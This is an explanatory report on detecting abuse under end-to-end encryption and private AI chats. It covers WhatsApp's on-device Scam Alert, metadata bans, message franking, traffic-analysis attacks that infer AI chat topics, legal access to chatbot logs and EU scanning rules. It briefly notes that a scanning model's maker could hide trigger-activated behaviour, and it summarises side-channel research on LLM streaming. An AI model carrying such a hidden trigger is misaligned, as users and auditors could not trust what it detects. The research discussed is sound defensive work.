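On 12 August 2026, Meta published a technical overview of Scam Alert, an optional feature that checks for scams in encrypted chats. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* reports that WhatsApp first gave the feature to some people testing the Android app.

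When a user turns on Scam Alert, WhatsApp downloads a small model to her phone. The model checks incoming messages from people who aren't in her contacts and looks for the wording and conversational patterns of known scams. Meta trained it on conversations that users had reported. If a message looks suspicious, the user sees a warning that the sender can't see. She can then block the sender, report the chat or continue. She can also mark the chat as trusted, which removes the warning and prevents further ones there. WhatsApp then asks whether she wants to share the last five messages she received, to help improve the model. Meta receives neither the messages nor the fact that the model flagged one unless she agrees to share them or reports the chat.

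Meta still wants to know whether the feature works, so phones report how many warnings users saw and what they did next. As with Private Processing, the data travels through a relay to a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE combines the counts from many people and adds random noise before releasing the totals to Meta. This should prevent Meta from learning anything significant about one person. The totals still depend slightly on what people's messages contain, so they fall just short of the guarantee of end-to-end encryption. But the loss of privacy is tiny compared with that from a report about a single chat.

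Scam Alert suits frauds like the Cambodian job scam, which began with messages from strangers. The model only needs to detect whether a message resembles a scam, not whether AI wrote or translated it. AI may help scammers vary their wording, but Meta can update the model on phones without updating the whole app.

Notebookcheck criticizes the feature for ignoring people in the user's contacts, where the site thinks the most dangerous scams occur. A criminal who takes over a friend's account, for example, would avoid the check. But checking only strangers leaves most of a user's private conversations alone and probably reduces false alarms. Meta's overview gives no accuracy figures, so outsiders can't yet judge whether these benefits outweigh the missed scams.

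### Could a warning become a report?

Scam Alert already scans messages on the phone and flags those that look harmful, which is most of what a reporting system would need to do. To turn it into a reporting system, Meta would have to change what the model detects, what the app does with the result, or both.

Meta has worked hard to make the first change visible. Before sending out a new model, it has to record the model's fingerprint in a public log, where entries can be added but not altered. Cloudflare signs each version, and phones reject any model without a valid signature. Phones request models anonymously and pick test versions at random, so Meta can't send a special model to one dissident. Researchers can obtain the models and test what they detect, and users can check on their own phones which messages the model flagged.

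This is much more open than Apple could have been about its list of illegal images, because scam messages are legal to possess and study. But it isn't complete proof. Abelson and colleagues warn that a model's maker can hide a behaviour that appears only in response to particular content, which testers might never try. Scammers can also study a published model, although secrecy wouldn't protect a program on millions of phones for long.

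The second change would be harder to spot because the log records the models but not the rest of WhatsApp. Meta could leave the model unchanged and update the app to send each warning to Meta's servers. As with any secret change to WhatsApp, researchers could discover this by reverse-engineering the app, but perhaps not immediately.

A government could also order the change openly, in which case detecting it would not be enough to stop it. Abelson and colleagues argue that once phones contain scanning software, only policy prevents its extension to other content. They treat warnings and reports alike, which understates how much the two differ for users today. A private warning can't lead to a false accusation, and users can switch Scam Alert off. But they are right that scanning could be extended. A company that has said publicly that it can detect scams on a phone without harming the encryption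 will find it harder to tell a government that scanning for something else is technically impossible.

Britain is an early example of such pressure. In June 2026, the government gave technology companies until September to introduce controls that stop children from sending or receiving sexually explicit images, according to TechRadar's *The UK's on-device scanning plan is a threat to enterprise environments*. Apple's existing feature lets a child continue after a warning, whereas the new controls would block the image. Signal called the plan "mass surveillance", according to TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026). That term fits a system that reports people better than it fits a block that operates only on the phone, but a compulsory check still removes the user's choice, which is one of Scam Alert's main protections.

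## How much do metadata and user reports reveal?

WhatsApp bans millions of accounts a year without being able to read their messages. It can still see how an account behaves, and anyone who receives a message can show it to the company.

### How WhatsApp finds abusive accounts

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes software that starts checking an account when someone registers it. The software looks at the account's phone number, internet address and mobile carrier. It treats the account as suspicious if someone has recently used a similar number for abuse or if known abusers have used the same network. At the time, about 20% of bans happened at registration, before the account had sent a message.

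The software then checks how the account behaves. Most people type messages one at a time, so an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, is almost certainly abusive. So is one that quickly creates dozens of groups. A new account that messages dozens of people who haven't saved its number is harder to judge, because it could belong to a spammer or to someone telling friends about a new phone. In such cases, WhatsApp considers the account's history, including how suspicious its registration looked.

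Reports and blocks from other users also count against an account. The system weighs hundreds of signals, and its engineers train it on the behaviour of accounts they have already banned. Users can appeal against a ban.

Some of what people put on WhatsApp isn't encrypted, including profile photos, which the company scans for child abuse images. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a review for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, cites WhatsApp's statement that it banned more than 300,000 accounts a month for suspected sharing of such material. The company's methods included analysing profile pictures and group information.

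In early 2019, WhatsApp banned about two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, over 75% of them without a recent user report. In the first half of 2025, it banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres, or about 1.1 million a month. The 2025 figure leaves out all other bans, so it doesn't show that bans have fallen.

### Which AI misuse leaves a trace

AI can write a different message for every target of a scam. This doesn't affect WhatsApp's checks on behaviour, which never depended on the wording. A scam centre still has to register many accounts and contact many strangers, as one in Cambodia did when it texted an OpenAI investigator.

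Metadata reveals much less about small-scale misuse. When a fraudster spends months courting one victim, the metadata shows two people messaging each other every day, as a real couple might. Four people planning an attack look like four friends. According to WhatsApp, about 90% of messages on its service in 2019 went from one person to another, and most groups had fewer than ten members.

Someone who asks an AI for dangerous knowledge may never use a messenger. If they use WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, the company can see that they opened the feature, but that doesn't distinguish them from people who opened it to ask about something harmless, such as a rash.

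| AI misuse | What the messenger's metadata shows | Who might report it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts sending scam messages | Bursts of messages to strangers, related registrations | The targets |
| Long fraud against one victim | Two people who message often | The victim, perhaps after paying |
| Fake nude shared in a group | A file sent to a group | A member who objects |
| Small group planning an attack | An ordinary small group | Nobody, if all are willing |
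| One person seeking dangerous knowledge from a private AI | At most, that they used the AI | Nobody |

### How a recipient can prove what someone sent

On Messenger, a user's report decrypts part of the conversation for Meta, as Meta's *Our Approach to Safer Private Messaging* (2021) explains.

But Bob could invent a threat and claim that Alice sent it. On an unencrypted service, the company could check its own copy. Facebook instead developed message franking, which it was using in Messenger's optional encrypted chats by 2016. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, set out how such schemes work. When Alice sends Bob a message:

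1. Her phone uses the message and a random key to compute a commitment, a short code that works like a sealed envelope. The code reveals nothing about the message, but nobody can find a second message that fits it.
2. The phone encrypts the message so that only Bob can recover it and the random key. It sends the platform the ciphertext, with the commitment attached.
3. The platform can't read the message, but it uses a secret key of its own to compute a tag, which records that this commitment came from Alice's account. It passes everything on to Bob.
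4. Bob's phone decrypts the message and checks that it fits the commitment. If it doesn't, the phone rejects the message.
5. If Bob reports the message, his phone sends the platform the text, the random key, the commitment and the tag. The platform checks that the tag is its own and that the text fits the commitment.

Bob can't frame Alice, because he would have to forge the platform's tag or find another message that fits the same commitment. Cryptographers call this receiver binding. Alice also can't send abuse that Bob is unable to report, because his phone would reject it. This is called sender binding, and Facebook's first design had a flaw in it that later designs fixed. The platform doesn't need to keep a copy of any message.

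In many encrypted messengers, Bob can be sure that a message came from Alice but can't prove it to anyone else, so she can deny sending it. Franking weakens this deniability by letting Bob prove to the platform that she sent the message, though not to outsiders who lack the platform's key. In 2021, Kamara and colleagues wrote that WhatsApp and Signal had kept deniability because both services considered it important for privacy.

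A group of people might file false reports to get an opponent banned, so WhatsApp looks at who is reporting whom. It puts more trust in a report about the first message from an unknown number. If the person reported didn't start the conversation, it looks for signs that the accusers are working together.

Even a genuine message can mislead when it is reported without its context. Suppose Alice tells a joke and then writes that her dog has died, and Bob replies "Ha ha". If she reports the exchange without the joke, Bob seems to be laughing at the dog's death. He may also have replied before her second message reached him. Namavari and Ristenpart propose that the platform count how many messages each person has sent and received, which takes four counters for a two-person conversation, and include the current counts in the tags it issues. A moderator could then see the order of the reported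 messages and how many Alice had left out, without reading the missing ones. This could help with AI-assisted fraud, in which each message may look harmless alone.

A verified report still proves only which account sent a message, not whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Other researchers have extended franking so that one report is enough to trace a message back through everyone who forwarded it. This might reveal who first shared a fake nude on a platform. Kamara and colleagues consider such tracing incompatible with end-to-end encryption, because the thousandth person in a chain could expose the previous 999 without their consent.

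### When nobody wants to report

Franking makes reports trustworthy, but someone still has to send one. If everybody in a chat wants the plan to succeed, the platform receives no report. Automatic detection has a similar limit. In an academic review, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) write that no scheme can stop a sender and a recipient who cooperate and have enough skill and motivation. They suspect that most people wouldn't go to the trouble, but know of no research on this.

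If four people planning an attack add an AI assistant to their group chat, the assistant can read their messages and could alert its provider. Such an alert would technically resemble a user report, because the assistant is one of the recipients. But Kamara and colleagues defend user reports on the ground that a participant chooses to reveal the message. An assistant programmed to report certain content would be carrying out its provider's choice.

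This system would provide what Scheffler and Mayer call "partial client privacy", which keeps every message confidential except those in a chosen category. It would work much like a phone that scans messages and reports them, with the same risk of false alarms. It would also miss any group that didn't invite an assistant.

Franking might be more useful for holding the AI's provider to account. In a private AI chat, the harmful message may be the AI's answer, and the user may need to prove what it was. If the service issued a verifiable tag with each answer, a user who had saved the conversation, or his bereaved family, could show that the chatbot had told him to stop taking his medicine, and the provider would not have to keep a copy.

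### What providers find useful

*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) surveyed companies about how they detect abuse. The survey went to 58 people in spring 2021, and Pfefferkorn analysed 13 responses from 11 organisations, including responses about WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram's messaging. Twelve of the 13 providers let users report abuse within the app. Nine used metadata, all of them to find spam and bots, and all nine looked at internet addresses, account names and how often an account acted.

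She also asked which method they found most useful for each of twelve kinds of abuse. The table gives the answers for seven of these kinds, with the number from the ten large providers in brackets. Some respondents didn't know or didn't answer.

| Type of abuse | Automated scanning of content | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | 7 (6) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) |
| Phishing and malware | 4 (4) | 1 (1) | 5 (3) |
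| Spam | 3 (2) | 3 (3) | 3 (2) |
| Bots | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 4 (1) |
| False information | 0 (0) | 3 (3) | 5 (2) |
| Terrorism | 2 (2) | 1 (1) | 4 (2) |
| Harassment | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 7 (4) |

In Pfefferkorn's survey of providers, which predates ChatGPT, user reports ranked as most useful for nine of the twelve kinds of abuse. But the three small providers had between about 2,000 and 24,000 active users each, and their answers count as much as WhatsApp's. Among the large providers alone, metadata ranked first for spam, bots and false information, the categories most like mass misuse of AI. The sample is tiny with or without the small providers. Pfefferkorn also recruited many respondents through personal contacts, relied on what they told her, and did not define "most useful".

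She concluded that encryption would do the most damage to the detection of child abuse images and might matter much less for most other abuse. Facebook reported 6.9 million fewer incidents after it encrypted Messenger, which fits her conclusion about child abuse images. Her conclusion about other abuse is harder to check because few other kinds have an official count.

Better reporting tools could make up some of the loss. Only eight providers in the survey let users report child sexual abuse images as such. Meta added an "involves a child" option to its reporting menu and said in 2021 that reports were growing by close to 50% a year. Meta's *Connect with confidence* explains that the company handles reports in order of severity. But more reports also mean more bad ones. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, it could act on only about 10% of the reports.

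Kamara and colleagues reviewed the technical proposals and judged user reports and metadata analysis the most likely to preserve privacy. They also called both effective, but there is less evidence for that. Scheffler and Mayer searched more than 5,000 papers and analysed 119 in detail, but found no quantitative research comparing how well different methods work against different kinds of abuse under encryption.

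Researchers also disagree about privacy. In another review, *SoK*, Rahalkar and Virgaonkar (2022) say that the moderation techniques in use all violate the goals of end-to-end encryption to some extent. This seems too harsh on user reports, since encryption never stopped a recipient from showing a message to someone else.

### Guessing the topic of an encrypted AI chat

AI conversations produce unusually revealing metadata. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces while the model is still generating it. Encryption in transit hides the words but adds only a fixed amount to the length of each piece. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café wifi can therefore record the pieces' lengths and timing, which form a pattern that depends partly on the answer's content.

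In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). In *Whisper Leak* (2025), the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each version to 28 models 100 times. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers on its size and timing. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

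Each classifier's score reflected how many target conversations it found and how few others it flagged, with 100% as a perfect score. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82 to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models, at 71 to 78%.

Real conversations about money laundering are much rarer than they were in the test. McDonald and Bar Or projected that if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, an observer could still find 5 to 20% of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. But even if a classifier made no mistakes on all 11,716 ordinary questions, its true error rate could be as high as about one in 3,900. At that rate, an observer who found 20% of the target conversations would flag about 13 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. The researchers advise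 reading the projection conservatively, although they expect accuracy to improve with more data and longer conversations.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) draws on 60,000 recorded exchanges with ten models. From the traffic alone, a classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as code, summaries or adversarial requests, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing. When several AI agents worked together, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing up to 90.7% of the time. These are laboratory results from downloaded models running on the researchers' own server. The study used only ten prompts per category and assumed that every conversation belonged to a category the classifier already knew.

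### How companies reduced the leak

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or didn't reply. The accuracy figures predate these fixes.

OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, as the internet company Cloudflare did after the earlier attack. When the researchers tested this on one Microsoft-hosted model, the classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. They still thought the remaining leak was probably too small to be a practical risk with current techniques. For an observer looking for rare conversations, even a small loss of accuracy can add far too many false alarms.

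Providers can also send several words at once. This worked well for most of the models tested, but the user sees the answer arrive in larger chunks. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already did this, probably for other reasons. A third method mixes fake packets with the real ones, which lets the answer arrive smoothly but typically doubles or triples the traffic. None of these methods removes the leak completely.

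### Why the leak is a poor basis for oversight

Traffic analysis might let an employer or a regulator watch for misuse without reading anyone's chats. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of traffic from AI agents, presents it as a promising way for organisations to govern agents without closely inspecting what users write. *Detecting Shadow AI*, a paper on finding unauthorised agents on company computers, is more sceptical. It points out that the method needs a monitoring point on the network and separate training for each agent and provider, yet gives only a probable answer and can't identify the user or program responsible. It also warns that inferring topics comes uncomfortably close to reading the content.

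The second position is more convincing, at least for conversations. A company may have good reason to learn that an unapproved agent is running on its network, but the topic of a chat is weak evidence of what the user intends. All 100 target questions in *Whisper Leak* were about the law on money laundering, and a student, a bank clerk or a money launderer could have asked any of them.

A hostile government could also use the leak that lets a regulator infer that someone is asking about a bomb to identify people asking about a protest. A regulator that relied on the leak would have a reason to discourage companies from fixing it, which would leave everyone exposed. If companies fixed it anyway, the regulator would lose its method of oversight, perhaps within months.

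The developer of an ordinary chatbot doesn't need to guess the topics of conversations from traffic because it already has the text. The provider of a service like Incognito Chat, which can't read the conversations, would be more tempted to do so, but this would reduce the privacy it had promised.

### The privacy cost of metadata

Ordinary metadata can be just as intrusive. If a civil servant messages a journalist for the first time the night before a leak appears, people can suspect who the source was without reading the message. Someone who contacts a cancer clinic and then a lawyer who writes wills has revealed something they may not have told their family. A record that a person opens a private AI chat at three every morning suggests that something is wrong, even if it doesn't show what.

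Kamara and colleagues acknowledge that metadata can expose who is talking to whom, and suggest reducing the risk by analysing it only on the user's own device. This would protect privacy well but rule out much of what WhatsApp does, because a phone has no data showing, for example, that a hundred other accounts registered from the same network that day.

A company can still limit what it keeps. It needs only a count to notice that an account has sent 100 messages in 15 seconds, and it can delete that count soon afterwards. Connecting the accounts of a scam centre may require weeks of records about who contacted whom, and the same records could identify a journalist's source. Signal could give a grand jury only two dates for each account. Keeping so little limits what it can expose about its users, but also leaves it with much less data to search when a scam centre starts using its service.

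## What can regulators and police see or demand?

OpenAI keeps far more data about its users than Signal does, so a judge can order it to hand over whole conversations. Regulators rarely see individual conversations. They set general rules for companies, such as Europe's rules on scanning private messages. Newer laws also require AI developers to report serious incidents to regulators.

### How American police get an AI conversation

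The main US law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which demands stronger reasons for more private information.

| Legal route | What justifies it | What police can get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | The information is relevant to an investigation | Basic account details, such as a name and login times |
| Court order | Specific facts suggest that the records matter to the case | Other records that don't reveal content |
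| Warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Prompts and answers |
| Emergency disclosure | The company believes in good faith that someone could die or be seriously hurt | Whatever the company chooses to share, including content |

Congress passed the Act long before chatbots existed, so lawyers have had to ask whether typing to a machine counts as communication. Pfefferkorn argues that it does in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. For more than 20 years, American courts have treated the traffic between a person and a website as electronic communication, and search terms as its content. Prompts and the model's answers are much like search terms.

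The federal government seems to agree. A Homeland Security Investigations agent in Maine cited the Act when he sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, although Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an old application. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. OpenAI's policy is to release content to the police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas. EFF argues that the Constitution requires a warrant for chat logs regardless of a company's policy.

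A warrant can reveal more as chatbots gain features. In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (June 2026), Christakis points out that memory turns a transcript into a profile built up over months. If the chatbot can also act as an agent, its records show what it did for the user in the real world.

### Searching for a person by their prompt

In the Maine case, the agents knew a prompt and ChatGPT's answer but not whose account they came from, so they asked OpenAI to identify the user. The FBI's warrant to xAI was more conventional because investigators already knew who the suspect was.

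If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that entered similar words. Police could demand such a list with a "reverse prompt warrant". After a poisoning, for example, they could seek the names of everyone who had asked about the poison. This might identify a killer who had left no other trace, but it would also give police the names of novelists, nursing students and worried parents who had asked the same thing. EFF's examples of sensitive prompts include "how to get abortion pills" and "how to protect myself at a protest".

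Google's experience with location data suggests how quickly such demands can grow. After it began complying with geofence warrants, which are warrants for data on everyone who was near a certain place at a certain time, they came to make up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. Writing before the Supreme Court heard *Chatrie*, a case about geofence warrants, Pfefferkorn doubted that any ruling would settle the question for AI. Many lower courts had narrowly interpreted the court's last big decision on digital searches, in 2018.

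EFF wants AI companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before handing over their data, and publish how many demands they receive. Warning users protects people the police have wrongly identified, but it could also help a guilty person destroy other evidence. Judges can often order a company to delay the warning, which seems a reasonable compromise if the delay has an end date.

### What a lawsuit can expose

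People who are not suspected of anything can also lose control of their chats. From May to late September 2025, a court order in The New York Times' copyright case required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, even of chats that users had deleted.

The order only required OpenAI to preserve the logs. In December 2025, the court told OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Within three months, the demand had grown to more than 100 million conversations. Nearly all of them belonged to people with no connection to the case. Removing a name also does little to protect someone who has described their job, town and illness in the chat.

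Other courts have made similar demands. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported in November that a New Mexico judge had told Meta to produce chatbot records in a case about children's mental health. Christakis expects such requests in ordinary divorces and employment disputes too. American law has no "AI privilege" like the privilege that protects what a client tells a lawyer. Courts have disagreed about whether people who use an AI tool to prepare a lawsuit give up the protection their preparatory notes would normally have.

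### When the company has nothing readable

Police can use a warrant to get only records that exist. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* points out that a court can't make Meta produce a conversation from WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, because the conversation isn't on Meta's servers. Meta could confirm that an account exists and perhaps that its owner opened the feature. Similarly, OpenAI may have little more than billing records for a zero-data-retention customer. If the customer keeps the records itself, as in Anthropic's newer arrangement, police can serve the warrant on the customer, but that would alert the customer, who may be the suspect.

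A preservation order wouldn't help much with Incognito Chat. The order against OpenAI worked because OpenAI already had the conversations in readable form and only needed to stop deleting them. Meta would have to rewrite the software in its trusted execution environment (TEE) to keep a copy, and then get users' phones to accept the new version.

It is unclear whether an American court could order that. In 2016, a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on it.

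Britain has a more direct power under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which may require it to be able to remove encryption that it applied itself. A judge must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal that it received one. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its optional encrypted backups to new users in Britain after newspapers reported that it had received such a notice. American officials said in August that Britain had backed down, but in October newspapers reported a second demand, limited to British users.

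The same power could probably apply to a messenger or a private AI chat. But it would be hard to use secretly against Incognito Chat, because software changed to copy conversations would appear in the public log of TEE software, even if researchers didn't know the reason for the change.

### Europe's argument over scanning

The EU has spent more than four years negotiating a law against child sexual abuse online, which its critics call "chat control". The European Commission's original proposal, in May 2022, included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages on users' phones. The European Parliament rejected that part, and in 2025 the member states did too (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). By June 2026, neither Parliament nor the member states were asking for general orders to scan everyone's messages, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026, *Proposal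 for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*).

The EU is still arguing about voluntary scanning. Its privacy law would normally stop messaging companies from searching private messages, so a temporary exemption allows them to look for child abuse. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, and for more than three months companies had no specific legal basis for these searches. The EPP Group's *immediate child protection online is essential but epp continues fighting*, a statement from the Parliament's main centre-right group, called this an "online blind spot".

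The exemption came back even though more members of the Parliament voted on 9 July to reject the new version (314) than to keep it (276), according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Rejection at that stage needed an absolute majority of 360. The Council approved the amended text on 23 July, with only Hungary against, and the exemption runs until 3 April 2028.

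The Parliament had limited the exemption so that it doesn't cover communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied" (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse online*, 2026). The words "will be" seem to include a message that is still on the sender's phone, so a company can't rely on the exemption to scan a WhatsApp message just before the app encrypts it.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the permanent law too. They still disagreed about what companies may look for in unencrypted messages and whose messages they may scan. The table is based on *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), which draws on a leaked German diplomatic cable from 18 November.

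| Position | Known abuse images | New abuse images | Grooming | Whose messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine governments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any user's |
| Several other governments | Yes | Yes | No | Any user's |
| Some governments | Yes | No | No | Any user's |
| European Parliament | Yes | No | No | Specific users', with prior approval |

A newer document leaked on 1 December. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, then chairing the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could lead to client-side scanning. Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December. The final round of negotiations was due on 8 December, and agreement was far from certain.

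Ireland's change, if it survived, would let companies that want to scan on phones claim a legal basis for doing so, but it wouldn't force Signal to scan anything. Companies may still come under pressure to scan over time. Under the draft, messaging services at risk of being used for child abuse would have to assess that risk, and some would have to reduce it, choosing their own methods. A regulator who found a company's other measures inadequate could point to competitors that already scan.

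Both sides have serious arguments. In the November cable, Spain's representative noted that campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, and the Commission's representative said legal uncertainty had kept some companies from searching widely across the EU. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, thinks courts would strike down any text that permits mass surveillance. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers also urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Better evidence will be available after 1 February 2027, when companies that scan must start publishing their numbers of hits and false positives, which the Commission must evaluate a year later (Alexandersson, 2026, *Chat Control 2*). It would have been more useful to have these figures before writing a permanent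 law.

The outcome will make little difference for most AI misuse. The law deals only with child sexual abuse, so even the broadest version would not cover fraud or planned attacks. The temporary exemption applies to messages between people, which probably excludes private conversations with a chatbot.

### What else Europe and Britain are considering

Separately, the Commission announced a technology roadmap on encryption in June 2025, meant to assess ways for police to access encrypted data without making everyone less secure. It planned to present the roadmap in 2026, and Christakis and Swire still described it as evolving in May 2026. The roadmap gives police no new power, but the Commission could use it to justify a later law.

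Britain already has a law that could require scanning. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. For terrorist content, the power covers only public posts. During the parliamentary debate, ministers promised that Ofcom would not demand scanning unless it was technically feasible. Both sides could claim success, since child protection groups kept the power in the law and messaging companies could argue that no existing technology met the condition. Ofcom had not used the power by the end of 2025. The government's newer plan for controls on children's phones would avoid the disagreement over feasibility by putting the check in the device.

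### Why Instagram lost its encryption

Governments can influence encryption without passing a law, and some observers think they did so at Meta. On 8 May 2026, Meta removed the end-to-end encryption that Instagram users had been able to turn on since 2021. Five days later, it launched Incognito Chat on WhatsApp.

Meta said that very few people had used the Instagram option and that anyone who wanted encryption could use WhatsApp. Christakis and Swire report a competing theory, that Meta gave in to the FBI, Interpol and child protection groups such as Britain's NSPCC. These groups had warned that encrypting Instagram by default would create a "dark space" for abuse.

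Both explanations could be true. Low use would make the feature easy to drop, but it doesn't explain the timing, and few people find a setting that they have to turn on for each chat. But no public document shows that a government asked Meta to remove it. Christakis and Swire suspect that Meta is deliberately dividing its services, with strong privacy on WhatsApp, where people mostly talk to those they know, and more moderation on Instagram, where strangers can find each other. This would make sense as a safety policy, since adults looking for children to groom can meet them far more easily on Instagram.

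Meta can now scan all new Instagram messages for child abuse, and police can ask for them with a warrant.

### What AI laws tell a regulator

Laws written specifically for AI require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents. These laws don't give regulators access to conversations.

| Law | In force from | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
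| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

The definitions of a reportable incident exclude most of the misuse that makes the news. Under SB 53, a harmful incident generally counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge shooting fell below the casualty threshold, so OpenAI would almost certainly not have had to report it. The woman arrested in Florida hurt nobody. SB 53 also covers some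 cases of stolen models and models that escape control, but these have little to do with what users write in private.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and can include a single death if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. A fatal shooting in Europe might therefore qualify if a chatbot had encouraged the attacker, although the company could dispute whether the chatbot led to the death.

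A bigger problem is that a developer can report only what it learns about. Suppose someone used a private AI chat to help make a weapon and was arrested before using the weapon. The provider would have no record of the conversation, so it would have no reason to file a report. If the person carried out an attack, investigators might find the chat on a seized phone and tell the provider, which would then have to consider reporting an incident that the police already knew more about than it did.

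The laws do give regulators some ways around this. California must provide a way for the public to report critical incidents, so a victim or researcher could describe something the developer had missed. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice asks developers to look for incidents in police reports, the news and social media, as well as in their own data. This is sensible because these sources can reveal harm even when the developer can't read the conversation behind it. But Meta, which now runs the largest private AI chat, declined to sign the code in July 2025.

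The frameworks that companies publish are probably more useful here than incident reports. A developer has to explain in its framework how it tests a model for dangerous abilities and what it does about them. Those tests measure what the model can do for anyone, including people whose conversations nobody will read, but they don't show whether anyone has used those abilities. None of the three laws requires a company to publish what share of its conversations it can't read, which would at least show how much misuse its incident reports could be missing.

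### Is the evidence going dark?

Police have worried about encryption for decades, and their complaint has changed with the technology. *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of an article by Peter Swire, Kenesa Ahmad and Michael Specter, who divide the debate into three rounds. In the first, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption during the 1990s but gave up in 1999. In the second, from about 2010 to 2015, encryption in transit became common, though police could still get readable data from cloud companies. The third and current round concerns end-to-end encryption.

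Police understandably expect a search that a judge has approved to work. When Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default in 2014, investigators complained that they would lose critical evidence even when they had a warrant, according to New America's *Debate*. At a discussion summarised in Future of Privacy Forum's *Discussing the Merits of Device Encryption*, the lawyer Carrie Cordero explained that the FBI had once worried mainly about listening to conversations as they happened, but now also feared losing stored information. An AI conversation can be especially good evidence because it may show, in someone's own words, what they intended.

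Swire and Ahmad first answered this complaint in 2011 by arguing that the police were in a "golden age of surveillance", as Swire recalls in Future of Privacy Forum's *Debating the FBI on Phone Encryption*. Phones record where people go, companies keep lists of whom they contact, and cameras can recognise their faces, all on a scale that did not exist when detectives relied on wiretaps. Swire and his co-authors think the argument still holds, and that governments asking for new limits on encryption deserve great scepticism.

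They also argue that end-to-end encryption blocks the police less often than people assume. A reader's comment on Schneier's post lists the five arrangements their article describes. In the first, only the users can read the messages. In two others, police may still get the content, either because a cloud backup holds a copy or because a company processes it as part of an online service. The remaining two are on-device scanning and the "ghost" proposal, in which a messaging company secretly adds an investigator to a chat.

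This reply is less persuasive for private AI chats. When a suspect messages another person, police can often get the messages from that person or from a backup. An Incognito Chat involves no other person, and its content may be gone unless the user saved a copy. Location records can place a suspect near a crime, but they can't show that he asked an AI how to make the attack worse.

Police had no AI conversations to read until chatbots became popular, so a detective who can't read an Incognito Chat is roughly where a detective was in 2021, but with richer data from other sources. The comparison is imperfect because some people who now ask a chatbot would once have used a search engine, which did keep a record. The golden-age argument is right that police can see more than they used to, but they may still not see enough to catch someone who becomes more dangerous with AI's help.

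Swire and his co-authors also object that if a company can open conversations for one government, others will demand the same. They call this the "least trusted country" problem. India can already order large messaging services to identify who first sent a message, and China requires internet companies to help its authorities with decryption. If Meta kept a way into its private chats for American judges, it would find it hard to refuse other governments.

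They also warn that a broad ban on end-to-end encryption would damage the security of banks, governments and company networks, since the same techniques protect remote logins and web connections. This objection is strong against a badly written law but weaker against one that applies only to consumer messengers, because a bank's connection to its own server would be unaffected.

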